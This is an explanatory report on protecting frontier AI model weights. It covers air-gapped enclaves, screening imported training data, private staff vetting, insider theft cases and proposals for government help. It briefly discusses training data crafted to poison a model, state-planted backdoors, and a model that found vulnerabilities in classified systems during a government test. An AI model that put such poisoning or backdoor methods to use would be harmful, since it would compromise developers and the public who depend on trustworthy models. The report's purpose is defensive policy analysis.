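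Each link between sites also needs at least two encryption devices in a row, from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one supplier's product doesn't expose the traffic. The devices must meet Level 3 of the four-level federal standard for encryption modules. The National Security Agency certifies stronger ones, but only the government and its contractors can get them.

These rules conflict with the growing practice of training large models across several sites, which gets around the limits on power and cooling at any one site. Guo and Tomlinson give the example of Microsoft, which connects distant data centers with dedicated optical fiber so they can train a model together almost in real time. They warn that attackers can target such connections and intercept the traffic.

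Under the draft, each enclave must stay within one facility, and no network may connect two enclaves directly. The authors speculate that separate sites could train independently and exchange updates once a day on encrypted drives. A courier can easily carry the 2 terabytes involved, but the delay is a problem because conventional training combines updates after every step, often within seconds. Unless researchers find a method that tolerates much longer gaps, a company would have to fit its training run into one site. The authors ask for evidence on whether any long-distance link can withstand attack by a state, and they may relax the rule if one can.

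### Data coming in

An isolated AI developer still has to import huge amounts of text, code and images, which may include material designed to corrupt a model during training or manipulate it later. The draft requires a physically separate staging area, where software screens everything before it enters the internal network. Staff then review what the software flags, or a sample of it if there is too much.

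ICD 705 offers little help here, because its rules for objects entering a room don't address what a model might learn from a document. According to the paper, the best available screening is insufficient against sophisticated attackers, and it is unknown whether research will solve the problem. For now, staging gives the company a place to stop known threats. It also lets the company record which version of the screening software checked each dataset, so that staff can recheck old data when the software improves.

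### Who approves the site

Under the draft, the company's chief security officer or site security manager would approve a Red Zone. The company would not need a government sponsor or face the long wait for accreditation, but it would also lose the independent check. The same employee could write the construction security plan and approve it while their employer was losing money on an idle data center.

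Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether self-certification provides meaningful assurance. It probably provides little on its own. An outside assessor with the power to refuse approval would be an obvious improvement, even if the government had no role.

Federal guidance doesn't yet fill the gap. Guo and Tomlinson mention limits on how fast data can enter and leave high-security sites, but they cover only the computing environment and leave the building, its power and cooling, and its staff to a separate project. Their draft is voluntary for private companies. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, notes that earlier NIST publications became requirements in federal contracts. If this draft does too, someone outside the company could eventually have a reason to check compliance.

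### What companies have adopted

Companies have adopted some of these measures separately. In May 2025 Anthropic described more than 100 security controls, including two-person approval for access to weights, a list of permitted programs on staff computers, and "preliminary" limits on outgoing data. These resemble the rules for a Weight Enclave, but Anthropic designed them mainly to stop sophisticated non-state attackers, and it continued to serve customers over the internet. Anthropic also reserved the right to turn the measures off if it found a model didn't need them.

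The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI kept some proprietary technology on offline computers and blocked outgoing internet connections unless staff had approved them. This is closer to an air gap, but it doesn't mean that OpenAI keeps the weights of its commercial models offline.

The task force is now building mock SL5 data centers in coordination with AI companies, according to a profile of one of its engineers by the research program MATS. These mock-ups could show how much the restrictions slow researchers down, which the written standard can't establish.

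### How well isolated networks have held

The best-known breach of an air gap is Stuxnet, malware that researchers discovered in 2010 and that most analysts attribute to the United States and Israel. It reached control systems at Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant, which had no internet connection, and damaged roughly a thousand centrifuges. Someone probably carried it in on a portable drive, perhaps unknowingly.

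Stuxnet shows that a state can get software into an isolated site. Stealing weights is harder in one respect, because the attacker must also get terabytes out. An air gap combined with a limit on outgoing data should therefore work better against theft than against sabotage, which may require only a small amount of incoming code.

Routine work can also weaken air gaps. Many data center operators separate the networks that control power and cooling from their other systems. Uptime Institute's *Real-time telemetry requires modern, flexible cybersecurity* (2026) reports that staff often cross this gap for reporting and maintenance, using portable drives, software interfaces or remote-access portals. An AI company would have to prevent such shortcuts for years, including during costly outages.

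At a Senate hearing on June 11, 2026, Senator Mark Warner said that Anthropic's Mythos model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. He attributed this account to General Joshua Rudd, who leads the National Security Agency and US Cyber Command. *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (Finley, 2026), an Associated Press report, gives a more limited account from an anonymous US official. In that account, the model identified vulnerabilities in highly sensitive systems within hours during a test by Anthropic and intelligence agencies. The official said this did not mean that the model had exploited them in that time. *Anthropic's Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (Constantin, 2026) also describes a test, not an outside breach.

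The official's version is probably more reliable because it is more specific and Warner was repeating what someone else had said. The agency declined to comment. Finley does not report whether the testers started inside the networks. If they did, the result is weak evidence of how well the air gaps around those networks work, but it still suggests that an intruder who got past the perimeter would find plenty to exploit.

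More than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives wrote to the government about a federal order restricting access to Anthropic's newest models. They argued that taking away the best defensive tools without a good reason was dangerous, and described the Mythos models as "quite good" at finding and exploiting software flaws but "not uniquely good". This is a reasonable argument against singling out one company's model, but it is no reason to worry less about classified networks, because if other models are about as capable, more attackers can search for the same flaws.

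## Vetting staff and deciding what needs the government

An AI company that approves its own secure rooms must also be able to trust the people who work in them. It can't simply apply for security clearances, because RAND explains that clearances are for people whose official duties involve classified information, and a company's own weights are not classified. The SL5 Task Force has therefore designed a private substitute, the Sensitivity Levels (SenL) framework.

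### A private clearance

Under the framework, a company gives every job one of five levels, based on how much access it offers to protected models and critical infrastructure. SenL-1 is ordinary corporate access, and SenL-5 is for the custodians of the weights. Everyone fills in a "Private SF-86", a disclosure form modeled on the government questionnaire, and the company checks it against sources that a private employer may lawfully use. Thiergart and colleagues describe how the demands grow:

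| Level | Checks and monitoring | Obligations added |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | Private SF-86, periodic criminal checks, account audits | confidentiality, consent to monitoring |
| SenL-3 | closer monitoring | reporting foreign contacts, limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | interviews with the employee and references | giving notice of travel, accepting two-person approval |
| SenL-5 | the same interviews, intensive monitoring of work in restricted systems | custodian rules, restrictions after leaving |

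The company rescreens people every 18 months at SenL-1 and every 13 months at SenL-5, or sooner if they move to a more sensitive job or monitoring turns up a concern. This is nominally stricter than the government's schedule. Under the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency's *Changes to the Five-Year Update Criteria* (2026), cleared contractors submit a new questionnaire only every five years. But the government's continuous vetting also draws on records that a company can't see.

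Thiergart and colleagues rely on two-person rules partly because they expect private vetting to miss some people. After Edward Snowden's leaks, the NSA required two authorized people to sign off on high-risk tasks, according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025). The rule works well against one disloyal employee but less well against a state that can place several agents and wait. Suppose a company has 50 custodians, two of them foreign agents, and picks two at random for each approval. The agents will be picked together on average once in 1,225 approvals, or about once every four months at ten approvals a day.

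### What a company cannot check

Government investigators can search FBI files and ask intelligence agencies what they know about an applicant. A company has to rely on court records, commercial databases and what people tell it. Lying on the government's form is a federal crime, but an applicant who lies to an employer usually risks only losing the job. Federal law also bars most private employers from giving polygraph tests, which some intelligence agencies use.

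Counterintelligence is probably the largest gap. A government agency may know that a consulting firm is a front for a foreign spy service, while the AI company knows only that one of its employees has a side job there. *Beyond Corporate Promises*, from Georgetown University's CSET, argues that sharing this kind of knowledge would help both companies and national security.

In March 2026 the SL5 Task Force called SenL the strongest feasible private approximation of a clearance. A later revision, *Personnel Screening*, describes vetting at the highest tiers as "an active area of research". It offers companies two paths, SenL or a formal government partnership, and says the partnership gives the strongest assurance but may need new legal authority. Even the best private system may not be good enough against a state's top-priority operation.

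State law limits private vetting further. California regulates background reports and gives employees rights over the personal data their employer holds. Illinois requires written consent before a company collects fingerprints or face scans, and people can sue if it doesn't get it. Thiergart and colleagues list monitoring in both states as an open question. California also voids most noncompete agreements, so a SenL-5 custodian in San Francisco could probably quit and join a rival the next day, though the company could still forbid them to reveal its secrets.

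The government generally reserves SCI access for US citizens, but a private employer can't copy that rule because federal law restricts hiring based on citizenship or national origin unless a law or government contract requires it. A company would instead have to judge each non-citizen's contacts and finances, often from foreign records it can't verify. The task force has not settled how to make this screening equivalent to the checks on Americans.

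The nuclear industry offers a possible compromise. Private companies run most American nuclear power plants, but federal rules require an FBI fingerprint check for anyone with unescorted access. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, cites the nuclear regulator as a precedent for exceptions to employment law. A similar rule for AI would give companies better records on their staff without classifying the weights, though it would do little for counterintelligence.

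### Three cases

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in May 2019. He began stealing files three years later, while a Chinese start-up was trying to recruit him, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The files described the hardware and software that Google's data centers use to train large models. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) reports that he uploaded more than 2,000 pages to a personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023, and later founded an AI company in China while still at Google. Prosecutors alleged that a colleague scanned Ding's badge at the office while Ding was in China.

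Screening Ding when he was hired would probably have found nothing. His uploads lasted about 11 months, so even the 13-month SenL-5 cycle could have missed them. The SenL rules on second jobs and travel closely match his conduct, but they depend on honest reporting or good monitoring. They might not have applied to him, because an engineer who never needs the weights could have a job with a low SenL. A network with no route to a personal cloud account would have been a more reliable defense.

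In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. In August a judge threw out the espionage counts for lack of evidence that he intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, but upheld the theft counts. The judge found the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. The theft still went on for most of a year at Google, one of the world's richest technology companies. In October the US sanctioned five Chinese entities linked to Ding, who is appealing the conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

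Jack Teixeira, an IT specialist in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, shared classified documents with an online chat group in 2022 and 2023. He held a TS/SCI clearance, which SenL tries to imitate. His job maintaining computer systems gave him access to intelligence he had no need to read. Supervisors noticed him looking at it and told him to stop, but the Air Force's inspector general found that some of them failed to report him properly. A ban on phones made little difference because he could copy out text or carry printed pages home. Someone could steal algorithmic insights in the same ways, but not terabytes of weights.

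Teixeira received a 15-year prison sentence in 2024, although he was apparently trying to impress friends rather than help a foreign state. A company has weaker legal protection. Trade-secret theft carries up to ten years per count, but prosecutors generally have to show that the thief meant to benefit someone other than the owner economically. An AI researcher who posted a training method to show off might escape that charge. Prison is a poor deterrent for someone who doesn't expect to get caught, as Teixeira's case shows, but it may do more to deter a researcher considering a bribe.

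The third case involves the vetting files. In 2015 the Office of Personnel Management, which then handled most federal background investigations, disclosed that hackers had stolen records on about 22 million people. Many of the files listed applicants' debts, relatives and foreign contacts, and the hackers also took about 5.6 million sets of fingerprints. US officials blamed China. A company that collects Private SF-86s would have a smaller but better-targeted set of files, which, if stolen, would show a spy agency which weight custodians have money trouble or family abroad. The company should probably guard those forms almost as carefully as the weights and keep them out of its ordinary personnel system.

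### Who would own, pay, vet and approve

The most detailed proposal for government help is *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, an essay for IFP by Sella Nevo, who led RAND's work on model weights. Nevo wants the government to develop the tools for SL5 over two to three years, even if companies don't adopt them all at once. The Defense or Energy Department would start with small pilot sites that run models but don't train them. In an emergency, those sites could also house a model that proves dangerous only after training. Full-scale sites would follow if the pilots worked.

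The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 is narrower. It calls for high-security data centers for military and intelligence use, and for standards to protect them against the most capable states. That would secure the government's copies of a model, but the developer's copy might stay on a less secure commercial cluster, where a thief could steal the same weights.

| | SL5 Standard | IFP plan | AI Action Plan |
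|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | the company | the government, with a public-private partnership as operator | not specified |
| Money | the company's | tens of billions of dollars; split not specified | no sum given |
| Vetting | the company, under SenL | screening designed by federal agencies | presumably ordinary clearances |
| Approval | the company's security staff | no accreditor named | standards from defense, intelligence and civilian agencies |

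IFP names no accreditor, but it proposes a test that would be better evidence of security than a certificate for the building. Every three months, teams led by the NSA, US Cyber Command and the CIA would attack important AI systems using previously unknown software flaws, physical break-ins and insiders' passwords.

Gladstone AI's *America's Superintelligence Project* (April 2025) considers a government-backed project to build the most advanced AI. It argues that developers must plan security into new data centers because many existing ones can't be adequately retrofitted. It also describes a sabotage attack that might cost about $20,000 and disable a $2 billion data center for six months or more. Preventing such an attack would require defenses other than limiting outgoing data.

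Two later proposals involve less construction. *After Mythos*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), recommends a small pilot for running models securely and voluntary NSA threat detection for AI developers. In *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue that the federal government must treat the labs' security as a national security responsibility rather than a private business decision. Their approach is addressed to the president, so it suits help that agencies can already give, whereas new spending on the scale of IFP's plan, or exceptions to employment law, would need Congress.

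### What the government has done so far

Actual policy is much more modest than IFP's plan. According to *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026), President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026 set up a voluntary framework for national security assessments and ruled out mandatory licensing before a model's release. Members of Congress introduced an American AI Security Act that September. The defense authorization act for fiscal 2026 directs the Pentagon to develop a security framework for the AI it buys. None of these measures pays for the large shared data centers in IFP's plan.

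Cooperation between AI companies and the government has advanced further through former officials. OpenAI put Paul Nakasone, a former NSA director, on its board in 2024. Rob Joyce, the NSA's former cybersecurity director, contributed to the draft SL5 Standard alongside OpenAI's security chief and Anthropic's deputy security chief. Former officials know how states attack, but hiring them doesn't give a company access to current intelligence or the legal power to search government records.

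A more direct test came in December 2026, after OpenAI and Anthropic told the government about weaknesses their models had found in cryptography. The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked them to pause this research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. In a joint statement on December 5, the companies did not announce a pause but said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to prevent their models from helping to develop new attacks.

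This arrangement is close to a private compartment, which the companies set up without putting the work in a government facility. It shows the limits of voluntary cooperation, because the NSA reportedly asked for a pause and the companies didn't announce one. The findings may be short enough for one person to remember, so their secrecy depends heavily on the few people who know them.

### Objections

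Strict vetting could drive away the researchers a project needs. AI Frontiers cites an estimate that nearly half of top-tier AI researchers are originally from China. That figure is based on where they earned their undergraduate degrees, so it includes some who are now US citizens and others who never worked in America. Dean Ball, then a research fellow at George Mason University, told AI Frontiers that top engineers ordered to live in rural North Dakota would join a start-up instead.

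Nevo replied that most lab work doesn't require direct access to the full weights, so SL5 rules would affect only small groups. That holds if a company is protecting only its weights. But under the March draft, anyone using the wider SL5 Network must sit in a Red Zone, and only SenL-5 staff may be there without an escort. A company that put most of its research on that network would have to vet most of its researchers at the top level or escort them all day. The later wording refers to unescorted access to Weight Enclaves, which fits Nevo's reply better. How much talent a company would lose therefore depends largely on whether it also wants to protect algorithmic insights.

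Secrecy is a harder problem. Criminal penalties that deter a spy could also deter an employee who wants to reveal that a model is unsafe. Secrecy has already spread to federal policy. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, notes that the administration had not published its AI framework by mid-October, so it was unclear which models the framework covered. A company can in principle protect its weights and still publish safety results or admit outside auditors, but this requires a rule about what stays public, because officials and companies both have reasons to keep embarrassing results secret.

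The cryptography findings are a difficult case because publishing the details could help attackers. That December, the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, because nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few labs. The NSA has conflicting interests, since it both protects American systems and breaks into foreign ones. Outsiders without access to the details of a flaw can't tell whether the agency is helping to fix it or exploiting it.

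Government help may also give a few officials too much control over AI. According to Rasser's *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026), the government caused two leading American models to go offline worldwide for 18 days in June 2026. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that the White House has also gained influence over the Commerce Department's AI center, whose officials were asked to report informally to a White House office. If that center certified secure sites, a president might be able to use security approvals to reward or punish companies.

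The June shutdown shows that the government can already stop a model without owning its data center. Refusing government help would therefore not remove that danger, and it would leave the strongest models under the control of a few executives. A better safeguard would be to have one agency check staff and another approve sites, and to let courts review refusals. IFP's plan involves several agencies but doesn't settle who would make the final decision.

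Cost and delay are arguments against large projects, but also reasons to start early. RAND's study of seven security compliance regimes warned that overly strict requirements could limit innovation and create barriers for small firms. War on the Rocks (2025) stresses that secure data centers take years to build. It also describes the view of some policymakers that companies already have good reasons to protect themselves. IFP responds that a company bears only part of the harm from an attack. For example, a foreign state could plant a backdoor for use in wartime without hurting the company's profits in peacetime.

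To offset the expense, IFP (2025) proposed Special Compute Zones, where federal help with sites and energy would make protection against nation-states commercially sensible. Vetting delays may also be easing. The *TW 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) from PAC, the council overseeing federal vetting reform, reports the fastest background investigations in over a decade. Faster checks won't shorten construction, so IFP's small pilots are probably the best thing to fund first. They would test staffing and operating costs before anyone committed tens of billions of dollars, and would provide at least one place to move a model in an emergency.
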